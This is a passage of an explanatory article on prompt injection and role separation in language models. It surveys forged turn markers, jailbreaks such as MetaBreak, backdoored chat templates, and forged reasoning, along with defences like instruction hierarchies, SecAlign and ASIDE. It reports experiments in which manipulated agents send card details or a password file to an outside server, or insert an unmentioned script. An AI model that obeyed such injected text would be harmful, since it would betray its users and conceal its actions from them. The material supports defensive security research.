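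On AgentDojo, five of the seven sets of borrowed markers did worse than plain text against Gemini. On InjecAgent, markers from an open model other than the target also often did worse. For example, Llama 4 followed 50.1% of plain instructions but only 14.0% of those in GLM-4.5's markers.

Markers from the same company's open model were a better guess at a closed model's markers. On AgentDojo, markers from gpt-oss raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and markers from Grok-2 raised it on Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Chang and colleagues conclude that many closed models use templates similar to those of their open relatives, which is plausible but inferred only from these success rates. An attacker who doesn't know which model is in use can also combine several sets of markers in one message, which succeeded more often than plain text on all three models they tested.

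HiddenLayer's researchers had used the same idea against Gemini in Google Workspace. Yeung describes an email containing markers borrowed from Google's open Gemma models. When a user asked Gemini about the email, the markers made it treat the text after them as a new conversation, and the researchers could make it display whatever they wanted. In their demonstration, Gemini hid the email's contents and offered a poem.

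Converting each message to tokens separately wouldn't have stopped the attack that used Gemma's markers on Grok-3. Grok-3's tokenizer is unlikely to have reserved numbers for those markers, so the model probably processed them as ordinary text and followed them anyway.

Another test of the same point, by Chang and colleagues, is less conclusive. They randomly altered 10% of the characters in the forged markers to get past software that deletes exact matches, and the attack still beat plain text on three models. However, a 12-character marker has about a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of staying intact, so some real markers may have survived.

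They also tested defences on Qwen3 and Grok-3. Three of these were marking off the tool's output, warning the model about injections and repeating the user's request. Under each one, attacks with forged markers still succeeded more often than plain-text attacks did with no defence. Two programs that detect injections did reduce the success rate, and they caught the invented conversation more often when it had forged markers. But when a detector flagged anything, it removed the tool's entire output, and the agent often couldn't finish the user's task.

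### Deleting control tokens from the input

A service can also delete every control token that a user types. In MetaBreak, Zhu and colleagues examined how well this works against jailbreaks. Their attack overcomes the problem that defeated ChatBug by getting the model to accept the extra markers that a service adds. It succeeded on 62.0% of requests to the four open models. Replacing its control tokens with random ordinary ones cut the rate to 28.6%, so the control tokens accounted for more than half of the attack's success.

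Deleting the tokens stopped the original attack, reducing the success rate to 26.4%, slightly below the rate for a plain request. But when the researchers replaced the deleted tokens with ordinary ones that affect the model in a similar way, the success rate returned to about its earlier level.

Such substitutes exist because a model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. If an ordinary token's embedding is close to a control token's, the model may respond to both in much the same way. Neither a filter that deletes reserved tokens nor the safe procedure for converting messages would stop the substitute, because it is an ordinary token.

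The substitutes' embeddings have to be very similar to those of the control tokens they replace. On Phi-4, a Microsoft model, a drop in similarity from 83.1% to 77.1% lowered the attack's success rate by 33.9 percentage points. An attacker also needs the model's embeddings to find good substitutes, so this method works only on open-weight models. Developers might be able to train control tokens so that no ordinary token has a similar embedding.

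Zhu and colleagues also attacked seven hosted models. Poe and HuggingChat are websites that offer models from many companies, and a simple test suggested that neither removed control tokens from users' messages. The last column gives results for PAP, an older method that rewrites a request to make it more persuasive and uses no control tokens. All figures are percentages.

| Service and model | Plain request | MetaBreak | Persuasive rewriting |
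|---|---|---|---|
| Poe, Llama 3.1 405B | 13.6 | 94.1 | 54.1 |
| Poe, Qwen2.5 72B | 21.4 | 50.7 | 63.0 |
| Poe, Gemma 2 27B | 14.3 | 47.5 | 39.3 |
| Poe, Phi-4 | 21.4 | 39.8 | 43.0 |
| HuggingChat, Llama 3.3 70B | 38.2 | 71.8 | 55.7 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 55.5 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 23.6 | 59.1 | 38.4 |

For GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, the researchers used the companies' APIs to label messages as the assistant's, and the companies' software added the real control tokens. These two results are therefore further evidence about customers who write the model's turns, not about typed control tokens, and no tokenizer setting would have changed them.

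The rates also overstate the danger. Some of the test set's 44 topics are fairly harmless, such as drafting a lease or promoting a religion, which is partly why plain requests succeeded so often. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 16% of the recorded successes for MetaBreak and 40% of those for persuasive rewriting were wrong. Even so, persuasive rewriting did better than MetaBreak on three of the seven models, so a service that blocked every forged marker would still have a serious jailbreak problem.

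### Messages that crash the server

Some control tokens affect the software that runs the model more than the model itself. At the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, Ding, Xu and colleagues showed in *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens* that a short text message could crash three widely used serving programs: vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Ollama.

The messages contained reserved placeholders for pictures or video. Normally, when a customer sends a picture, the software puts a placeholder in the token stream and stores the picture's data separately. vLLM counted the placeholders and looked up one set of data for each. If a customer typed a placeholder but sent no video, vLLM looked for data that didn't exist and crashed. A single request crashed vLLM or Ollama. With TensorRT-LLM, the first request left the program in a faulty state and the next one crashed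 it.

One copy of a serving program often handles requests from hundreds of customers, so one person's message can interrupt the service for all of them. Training a model to respect roles does not prevent this, because the fault is in the serving program.

The researchers reported the problem in July and August 2025. By the time of the talk, vLLM, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft had fixed it in the affected products. Ollama, SGLang, the TensorRT-LLM project and the Hugging Face serving program's team had not responded. The developers of MLX, a program for Apple computers, did not consider it a vulnerability, and Meta replied that attackers could only deny service to themselves.

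Ding and colleagues then ran an automated search for a worse flaw, a way to read or change other customers' conversations, and found none. But they had tested the services only from the outside, and they recommend a closer study.

### A template is a program

All these attackers have to get their markers past software that someone else controls, but whoever writes a chat template does not. Most templates use Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops, and the serving software runs the template for every request. Developers need these features to format tool calls or switch reasoning on and off, but a template can also add any text its writer chooses.

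People who download a model often get its template from a stranger. Companies usually publish their models at full precision, and volunteers compress them so they can run on ordinary computers. GGUF, the common format for the compressed versions, stores the weights, tokenizer settings and template in one file. A volunteer can edit the template without changing the weights.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, studied what a malicious volunteer could do. They added fewer than ten lines to a template so that it checks the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If T is the original template, m the conversation and p a hidden instruction, the altered template T′ produces

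T′(m) = p followed by T(m), if the latest user message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The attacker picks a trigger phrase that the intended victims are likely to type anyway. When the phrase appears, the template inserts the hidden instruction into the system text, ahead of anything the operator wrote. Without the phrase, the template produces the same output as the original, so ordinary testing won't reveal the change.

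In one test, the trigger was a polite request to answer precisely, and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Across 18 models, average accuracy on simple factual questions fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. On its own, either the trigger or the altered template had almost no effect. In another test, the models inserted a web address chosen by the researchers into an average of 90% of answers when the trigger was present, and never without it. The results hardly changed when the researchers ran three of the models in four serving programs.

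Larger models within a family usually followed the hidden instruction more faithfully, as expected, because developers train models to obey system text and better models do so more reliably. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters still answered 19.2% of the questions correctly, whereas Llama 3.1 with 70 billion answered only 0.2% correctly. Qwen3-4B was the main exception, at 67.6%. The experiment showed that a stranger can write a model's system text by changing a file, not that the models have a new weakness.

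In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found less consistent results when they hid an instruction in the chat template to misclassify text containing a trigger word. On film reviews, Llama 3.1 70B gave the attacker's chosen label 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% by default. On product reviews with six possible labels, the attack had no effect on a Mistral model. Wang and colleagues also report near-perfect success on three closed models, but they couldn't alter those models' templates and put the instruction in the system prompt instead, so these results show only that the models follow their system prompts.

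### Altered templates in agents

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts on what it reads. Fogel and colleagues tested a Qwen3-14B model with browser-use, a popular program that lets a model operate a web browser. They had altered the model's template so that the text of a payment form triggered the attack. In all four trials that reached the payment page, the agent sent the test customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in three other trials that never reached that page.

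They also altered the template of a coding model used with OpenHands, a platform for programming agents. When a developer asked the agent to make an application ready for production, it did the work but also added a script from the researchers' server to the web page, without mentioning the script in its explanation. The script ran for anyone who later opened the page, including people who had never used the model.

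The usual defences against prompt injection had little effect. On AgentDojo, the altered template made an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model carry out the attacker's task in 60.9% of cases, and marking where tool output began and ended did not measurably reduce that rate. Such defences apply to what users and tools send, but the template puts its instruction in the system text. In a second set of tasks, a warning in the prompt cut the Mistral model's rate from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

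### Who should check the template?

Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, where most open models are published, and the site's security scans didn't flag them. The scans look for malware and unsafe code, and the models' templates contained neither. Developers began restricting the code that templates can run after a 2024 flaw let templates run arbitrary programs, but such restrictions wouldn't have helped here, because a hidden instruction needs only the ordinary features of the template language.

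Fogel and colleagues told Hugging Face about the problem in June 2025. The company decided it was not a vulnerability in its system and planned no immediate changes. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

This is partly reasonable, because many organisations add their own instructions to templates for good reasons, and a site can't treat every addition as an attack. Fogel and colleagues themselves found that putting safety text in both the template and the system prompt raised the refusal rate for jailbreak attempts by an average of 12.5%, and the models still answered all the harmless test questions. But those were simple factual questions, so the test probably wouldn't have detected an overcautious model.

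But leaving the check to users is hard to defend, because a template can run to hundreds of lines and Hugging Face already identifies the template in each file. In April 2026, the site hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, which contained only 3,130 distinct templates. A company of its size could review each template once and flag any new one that adds text in response to a particular phrase. A skilled attacker could disguise the phrase, as Fogel and colleagues warn, but the disguise would itself be suspicious. Automatic review by a language model looks less promising, since Wang and colleagues found that it caught only a small share of their malicious templates.

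An operator who knows where the original model came from can do a simpler check with a tool Fogel and colleagues published, which compares the template in a downloaded file with the developer's own. The template is readable text, so extra lines show up immediately, unlike a backdoor trained into the weights.

### Templates sent with a request

Some serving programs, such as vLLM, also let the customer supply a template in the request. A researcher can use this to compare layouts without restarting the server. But if the server accepts the template, the customer can place control tokens anywhere, much as if they were running the model themselves.

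vLLM's documentation says the server doesn't trust chat templates sent in requests unless the operator turns on a setting that allows it. While that setting is off, which is the default, the server always uses the operator's template or the one that came with the tokenizer. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, the guide to that company's version of the program, gives the same default.

vLLM's older documentation doesn't list this setting, and the developers probably added it because of a security flaw. In October 2025, GitHub's *GHSA-6FVQ-23CW-5628* (2025), a security advisory, warned that a customer could send a template that used up the server's processor time or memory. Since a template is a program, a few nested loops are enough. Blocking the template field alone would not have been sufficient, because a customer could also put a template among the arguments, the values that a request passes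 to the operator's template. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-61620*, an entry in a security company's database, the flaw affected versions from 0.5.1 onwards, and version 0.11.0 fixed it.

Customers could also use the arguments to block the server for long periods, as OSV's *CVE-2025-62426* (2025) describes. Version 0.11.1 fixed this too. Customers still need arguments for ordinary purposes, such as turning off reasoning in Qwen3 models for a single request, which is the advice in *Disabling reasoning of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking per request*, a thread on vLLM's forum. Passing an argument gives the customer much less power than supplying a template, because the operator's template determines what each argument can change.

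vLLM's default concerns only the template. Its request format also has an option to continue the final message, which is prefill. A customer who can't supply a template may therefore still be able to write the start of the model's answer.

### What tokenizers do with typed markers

Tokenizers are less protective by default. When Willison tested Hugging Face's library in 2024, it split typed markers into ordinary tokens only if the user turned on an option, which had been available since August 2023. Willison expected the library's template function to handle typed markers correctly, but wanted someone to confirm it.

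Ding and colleagues put the share of open models with the option switched on at about 0%, and add that serving programs would not start with it on. They don't explain why, but the order of the steps may be the cause. A Jinja2 template produces a single string. If the software converts that string with splitting switched on, the tokenizer breaks up the template's own markers along with the typed ones, and the model no longer receives the tokens that mark where each turn begins.

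An operator who wants this protection therefore needs software that tokenizes each message separately before adding the control tokens, since changing one tokenizer setting isn't enough.

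## Training and building models to tell trusted text from untrusted text

Software that tokenizes each message separately stops outsiders from creating real control tokens, but the model can still ignore the boundaries those tokens mark. For example, it can follow instructions in a web page even when the page is correctly placed inside a tool result. Developers first wrote down a ranking of whose instructions take priority and trained models to follow it. Researchers have since tried changing the model's design so that every token carries a label for its source.

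### Whose instructions count

OpenAI researchers set out the basic idea in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). They compare a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, including programs from strangers. They propose ranking the application's system message first, then the user's messages, then the model's own output, and finally the results of tools such as web searches.

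A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. For example, if the system message tells the model to act as a car salesman and the user asks for answers in Spanish, the model should comply. But if the user tells it to sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

OpenAI now publishes a longer ranking in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level. The table follows the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*.

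| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec, which no message can override |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or through system messages |
| Developer | Customers who build on the API, and defaults that they can change |
| User | End users, and defaults that they can change |
| Guideline | Defaults that the context alone can override |
| No authority | Assistant messages, tool results, quoted text, files and images |

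OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), an updated version of the ranking is now in a section on faithfulness to human intent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found the ranking fundamentally unchanged, but noticed that manipulation by third parties is now a separate risk category. The older version treated it as one way a model might come to pursue the wrong goal.

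The bottom row matters most for people who write in the model's turn. The 2025 Spec defines an assistant message as text sampled from the model, but adds that developers may send assistant messages the model never generated. These messages have no authority, so an invented earlier turn in which the model agreed to something shouldn't bind it. The Spec also tells the model not to let its own previous messages change how it interprets higher-ranked rules.

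This rule fits an invented history better than it fits prefill. An invented promise works like an instruction, which a model can disregard. A prefilled opening doesn't tell the model to do anything, so a ranking of instructions gives little guidance on how the model should continue it.

A model that ignored all instructions in tool results would be a poor assistant. A user who asks a coding agent to add a feature, for example, usually expects it to follow the project's README. The 2025 Spec therefore lets users delegate authority without saying so, and leaves the model to judge how far the delegation goes. A project file in the current folder deserves more trust than a file among the downloads, and a random web page deserves none. OpenAI advises developers to put outside material in a special block for untrusted text if one is available, and otherwise in a structured format such as JSON.

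*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a long document on Claude's values that Anthropic says plays a crucial role in training. It tells Claude to treat instructions in emails, documents and tool results as information, not orders, and to match its trust in each channel to how secure that channel is. A channel that only Claude can write to is typically safer than one that operators or users can write to, but Claude should not assume that any channel is fully secure. Prefill and editable reasoning fields undermine the distinction between these two kinds of channel.

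Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect that Spec.

### Training on conflicts

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of invented conversation. In one kind, the instructions fit together. To create these, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed the pieces at different levels. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.

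For instructions that conflict, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. Let s be the system message, d the harmless material and i the injected instruction. The researchers obtain an answer y* that ignores i, then train the model to minimise

−log P(y* | s, d, i)

In one example, the system message contains an instruction to list the main verbs in a text, and the text contains an instruction to become a greeting bot. The correct answer is a list of the verbs in the second instruction.

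To produce injections for web browsing, the researchers trained a second model and rewarded it whenever it confused the first. They treated every instruction on a web page as a conflict, which is simpler and stricter than the Spec's later rule about delegation. They left some attacks out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser, to test whether the training would generalize to them.

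The comparison model had the same general training without the hierarchy examples. Wallace and colleagues report that robustness improved by up to 63% on their main tests and by up to 34% on the kinds of attack they had left out of training. Explaining the hierarchy in the system message instead of training on it worked far less well. The trained model followed most harmless requests nearly as often as before, but it followed fewer in two sets that the researchers had designed to resemble attacks, one of which asked innocent questions about the system message.

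StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues published the same year, uses a simpler division into instructions and data, and the model should never obey anything in the data. The software puts reserved delimiters around each part and deletes any copies of them from the data, so an outsider can't close the data section early. The developers then train the model on examples in which the data contains an injected instruction and the correct answer ignores it. This suits a program that summarises or translates documents, where nothing in the document should count as an order, but it suits a general chatbot less well because a user's message is usually both instructions and data.

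SecAlign (2025), by some of the same researchers, changes the form of training. Each example has an input x that contains an injection, a good answer g that does the user's task, and a bad answer b that obeys the injection. The model learns from the pair through a standard method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ( β × [ log (P(g | x) / P₀(g | x)) − log (P(b | x) / P₀(b | x)) ] )

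Here P₀ is the model before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how far the model may move from P₀. StruQ's training only makes the good answer more likely, while SecAlign's formula also rewards the model for making the bad answer less likely, which widens the gap between the two. The SecAlign paper reports that the method reduced the success rate of various injections to below 10%, including attacks more sophisticated than those in the training data. A later version, Meta SecAlign, applies the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with public weights.

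Later work has tried to train models to follow rankings with more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that no published recipe had gone beyond three or four levels. It uses five, modelled on the structures used in production systems, and changes the training formula to penalize violations near the top of the ranking more than those near the bottom. For example, a model is penalized more for letting a tool result override the platform's safety rules than for letting one override a user's style preference.

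### What models learn in place of roles

Wallace and colleagues took their model's success on unfamiliar attacks as a sign that it had internalised the hierarchy. But in their prompt injection tests, the attack always comes from the lower-ranked source, so a model could also do well by recognising what attacks look like, regardless of where they appear.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, designed a test that distinguishes the two. They wrote system messages that limited what the model may answer, then added a sentence telling it to ignore those limits. They put the sentence in the user's message in half the cases, where it should not override anything, and in the system message in the other half, where the developer is entitled to write it. The table shows how often each version of GPT-3.5 refused.

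| Model | Override in the user's message | Override in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Before hierarchy training | 100% | 74% |
| After hierarchy training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The trained model had become less sensitive to roles. Training should have preserved or widened the difference between the two columns, but the difference nearly vanished. The test has a minor weakness, because a system message that sets a rule and then cancels it is contradictory, so a refusal isn't clearly wrong. Wang and colleagues built their own training data using OpenAI's recipe, so the result applies to the method and doesn't show how OpenAI's own models behave.

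To find out what models use instead, they then trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks, so the model couldn't pass the later tests by memorising attacks. Each example had a task in the system message and a user message that could be read as either material for the task or a request. The correct answer treated it as material.

The trained model resisted many more attacks than the original, but some of its failures were odd. In one case, it had to check whether the user's text contained a password. The user instead asked it to check the grammar of the phrase that grants access, and it granted access by doing so. Grammar checking resembled the tasks that had appeared in system messages during training, so the researchers suspected that the model treated certain kinds of task as privileged wherever they appeared. They tested this by swapping the contents of the system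 and user messages in their validation examples, and the model's answers stayed largely the same.

Adding swapped examples to the training data helped a good deal. The table gives the share of attacks that the model resisted.

| Attack set | Original | First training | With swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, asking for a summary | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Gandalf, asking to ignore the rules | 0% | 86% | 94% |
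| TensorTrust, extracting the prompt | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| TensorTrust, hijacking the answer | 4% | 33% | 72% |

The researchers then found a second shortcut. Many developers begin a system message with general remarks, such as a sentence saying that the model is an AI assistant, before the task. When the researchers did this, performance on one simple attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Putting the same remarks after the task lowered performance much less. The model was apparently giving special weight to whatever was nearest the start of the text, and treating the task and the attack alike.

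To check whether distance was the cause, they moved the task further from the start without adding any meaningful text. In one version they inserted blank tokens. In another they left the text alone and changed only the position numbers, which mark each token's place in the sequence. In both versions, the model gradually stopped treating the task as an instruction.

Developers can also add training examples for this shortcut, and Wang and colleagues found that doing so helped. But they expect the process never to end, since each new dataset will probably contain some new shortcut. They think the underlying problem is that a few control tokens at the edges of a message are too weak a signal. They strengthen the signal by leaving a gap between the position numbers of the system message and those of the user's text. If the system message occupies positions 0 to 8 and the gap is 500, the user's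 text starts at 509 instead of 9. The order within each message stays the same, but every token of the user's text now has a number that sets it apart. They report substantial improvements.

### A label on every token

The gap in the numbering is one way to mark where each token came from. Another is to change the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. In an ordinary model, the word "delete" has the same embedding whether the user typed it or a stranger's email contained it, so the model has to infer the source from context.

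Instructional Segment Embedding, or ISE, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a learned list of numbers for each role. If e is the token's embedding and v is the list for data, the model receives e + v. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees instead. They split each embedding into pairs of numbers and apply the same rule to every pair:

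(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

Suppose a token's embedding has only two numbers, (3, 4). As part of an instruction it stays (3, 4). As part of an email it becomes (−4, 3). The length is the same in both cases:

√(3² + 4²) = √((−4)² + 3²) = 5

The dot product, which measures how far two lists of numbers point the same way, is zero:

3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0

The two versions are therefore perpendicular, although the model can recover either from the other. Rotation also preserves the distances between data tokens, so words with similar meanings stay close together and the model can reuse most of what it learned before.

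Addition may separate the two versions much less. If the learned list were (1, −1), an invented example, the token (3, 4) would become (4, 3), which points in almost the same direction. Their dot product is 24, and the maximum for two lists of that magnitude is 25. A real model could learn a larger offset, but the method doesn't force it to.

An outsider can't type either kind of label because the label isn't part of the text. The software that prepares the input produces two lists of equal length, one with the token numbers and one with a 0 for each instruction token and a 1 for each data token. In an email program, the user's question gets zeros and everything in the inbox gets ones. An attacker can put any words in an email, including a forged turn marker, but every token will get a 1 and the model will rotate it. The model also rotates lookalike markers made of ordinary tokens, which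 safe tokenization doesn't catch.

The labels are reliable only if the software knows where the text came from. If a user copies a suspicious email into their own question, the software labels the email with zeros, like the rest of the question. A customer who assembles the input for a hosted model would presumably also choose the labels, and someone who runs the weights themselves can set every label to zero. Labels can therefore protect customers and users from people who write web pages, but they don't protect a provider from its customers.

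### How well the labels work

Zverev and colleagues compared three versions of each of six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The first had only delimiters around the data and a prompt explaining them, the second had ISE, and the third had ASIDE. All three had the same training on about 52,000 ordinary instructions and no attacks, so any difference between them should come from the design.

Their main measure avoids the flaw that Wang and colleagues found in other tests. The researchers put the same unrelated instruction sometimes among the instructions and sometimes in the data, and a model scores well only if it obeys in the first case and not in the second, so recognising suspicious wording doesn't improve its score. ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over delimiters alone, while the models remained about as useful on ordinary tasks. When the researchers tried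 other angles on Qwen3 8B, 90 degrees gave the best separation.

The next table shows attack success rates averaged over the six models. In the first four tests, the attack is in a document or other material the model has to process. In the last three, the user is the attacker.

| Test | Delimiters only | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, attacks in text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, attacks in code | 15.4% | 14.6% | 8.7% |
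| StruQ test, attack after the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ test, attack before and after the data | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |
| TensorTrust | 45.2% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| Gandalf | 56.1% | 52.8% | 46.7% |
| RuLES | 72.1% | 75.3% | 72.1% |

ISE hardly helped, and ASIDE helped on every test except the last. Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. When the attack came after the data, ASIDE cut its success rate from 33.4% to 9.6% on Mistral 7B, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. The biggest drop was on Qwen3 8B, from 47.0% to 8.1%, but its size is uncertain because the figure for delimiters varied widely between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points.

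The attacks in the StruQ test are also crude, since they are instructions to print a single word. A 28% success rate for such attacks is far too high for an agent that can send money. But these models had no training against injections, and a developer could add SecAlign's preference training to a model with rotated embeddings.

Zverev and colleagues also looked inside the models to see why rotation (ASIDE) works better than addition (ISE). With either method, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the first layer. With ISE, the difference faded in later layers to about the level of an ordinary model, but with ASIDE it stayed clearer throughout. In Llama 3.1 8B with delimiters only, the internal signal for "this is an instruction" was active on 39% of the tokens in injected instructions. ASIDE reduced this to 15%.

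The most convincing evidence that the label itself affects whether a model follows injected instructions comes from an experiment on a trained ASIDE model. The researchers gave only the injected words the unrotated embeddings that instructions have. The model then followed the injected instruction almost twice as often, even though the text was unchanged.

ASIDE has so far been tested only in single exchanges with two kinds of text. A real conversation has several turns and at least five roles. Rankings with more than two levels would need further rotations, which Zverev and colleagues leave to later work. The same approach might help with prefill. The software that runs a model can distinguish tokens the model generated from tokens somebody supplied, so it could label them differently. The model would still need training in how to treat the two kinds of token, and Zverev and colleagues did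 not try this.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from fixed collections of attacks, but a real attacker who fails will change the wording and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero for most of them. The 12 included StruQ and Meta SecAlign.

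This seriously weakens any claim that training alone makes a model safe to expose to hostile text, though it doesn't show that the training is useless. An attacker who plants text on a web page often can't see how the agent reacts, and may not get hundreds of attempts against the same model with the same tools. How well the training protects against such an attacker depends on how well an attack developed against one copy of a model works on another. With an open-weight model, the attacker can test attacks on their own copy for as long as they like.

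Wallace and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2024 that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks, and that it was unclear whether any model could be robust enough for high-stakes work as an agent. They saw their training as one layer of defense, to be combined with safeguards outside the model, such as asking the user to approve certain actions. Zverev and colleagues likewise suggest combining ASIDE with CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that work outside the model to control how instructions and data flow through an application. For example, if an email program can't send a message to a new address without the user's consent, even an injection that completely fools the model can't forward the inbox to a stranger.

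An outside control of this kind requires someone to decide beforehand which actions are dangerous, and it can do little about an injection that only distorts a summary. The main protection against that kind of harm is still the model's own ability to tell data from instructions.

### What providers have adopted

OpenAI already trains its gpt-oss models to rank five roles, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes such deliberate training as general practice among model providers. The paper adds that even ordinary training data teaches the ranking by accident, because much of it now consists of logged or generated conversations in which the assistant almost always follows the system message. Models trained on these conversations learn to obey system messages, and their own conversations then become training data for later models.

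Labels inside the model are at an earlier stage. Wallace and colleagues listed special embeddings for each level as an idea for future work in 2024, and the ASIDE experiments tested models only up to 13 billion parameters. To use such labels, a provider would have to retrain its models, carry the labels through all the software that handles requests, and give customers a way to mark which text came from outside. OpenAI's block for untrusted text is a step towards letting customers mark that text, regardless of how the model uses the information.

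*When Context Gets Root* argues that training a model to respect roles makes correct labelling a security requirement, because the model gives more influence to text with a privileged label. Attackers exploit this influence when they forge markers in tool results or alter chat templates. A provider that trains its model to obey roles more reliably therefore has more reason to control who can assign them.

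## Reasoning forged in plain text by outsiders

Even if a provider fully controls its role labels, a model may treat text as coming from the role it sounds like rather than the role it is labelled with. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) names this failure role confusion and demonstrates it with an attack called chain-of-thought forgery, which needs no prefill, reasoning field or control tokens. The attacker writes a passage in the style of the model's own reasoning and puts it in a user message or on a web page.

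### Forged reasoning in a user's message

For each harmful request, a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the request and samples of the target model's real reasoning, then wrote a short forged passage concluding that a rule permits the request. Some target models hide their reasoning, so the researchers collected samples with prompts that made these models include it in the visible answer. The researchers sent each request and its forged passage together as one user message, and did not revise attempts that failed.

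They tested six OpenAI models on the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. The requests alone, and standard jailbreaks, succeeded 0–4% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the average success rate to about 60%. The rate was above 80% for the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and ranged from 17% to 52% for the three GPT-5 models. The attack also succeeded on 92% of requests to GLM-4.6, 84% to Kimi K2 Instruct and 74% to MiniMax-M2.

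Ye and colleagues tested whether the forgeries worked because the models found their arguments persuasive. They first replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt or a lucky coin. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible ones, so a good argument was not necessary. The researchers then had the original forgeries rewritten in ordinary prose that kept the argument but lost the style of the model's reasoning. Success fell from 61% to 10%, so a good argument was not enough either.

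The choice of targets may have helped the attack. OpenAI trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to consider its safety policies in their reasoning before they answer, and a forgery that cites a policy imitates that step. The results on the three Chinese models suggest the weakness extends beyond models trained this way, but the developers of those three may have trained them on similar reasoning.

### Forged reasoning on a web page

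In a second experiment, an agent had to summarise a Wikipedia page. It could run commands on a computer that held a file of passwords. The researchers hid a command in the page to send the file to an outside server, and the user's request warned the agent about malicious commands in the page.

The command alone succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% of the time on every other model. Adding a paragraph of forged reasoning that approved the upload raised the rates to 56–70%. The researchers counted any attempt to send the file as a success, whether or not it arrived.

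In one run, the agent first noted in its real reasoning that uploading secrets wasn't allowed. It then adopted the forged justification and sent the file.

### How a role probe works

These results show that style changes what models do, but they don't explain why. A model might correctly represent the text as coming from a user and still follow it. Ye and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model by building role probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal state as input.

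They took 250 passages of web text unrelated to chat and put each one inside the tags for each of five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), which gave 1,250 sequences. They added filler text so that the words stood at similar positions in every version. Because the words were the same in all five versions, a classifier could tell them apart only by the effect of the tags.

The researchers ran the sequences through the model and recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers h, at each token of the passage. They ignored the states at the tags themselves. The probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b for each role, then converts h into a probability for each role r:

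P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

The sum covers all five roles. For example, if a token's total is 3 for reasoning and 0 for each of the other four roles, its probability of being reasoning is e³ / (e³ + 4), or about 0.83. Ye and colleagues call this probability the token's "CoTness". It can more plainly be called the token's reasoning score, and tokens likewise have a user score and a tool score.

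They then applied the probe to an ordinary conversation between a user and gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, while the user's words scored 3% and the model's answers 5%. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85%, and its user score was 2%.

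The probe's training data contained no conversations and nothing that linked writing style to role, so the probe could only have learned how tags change the model's internal state. Reasoning-like style evidently changes that state in much the same way, and in this conversation it had a stronger effect than the genuine tags.

The 85%, 83% and 85% come from a single conversation with a single model, gpt-oss-20b, which is an unusually favourable case. In their write-up of the paper, Ye and colleagues note that user and assistant text were easy to separate in every model they tested, that reasoning was easy to separate in fewer of them, and that gpt-oss-20b separates all the roles especially well.

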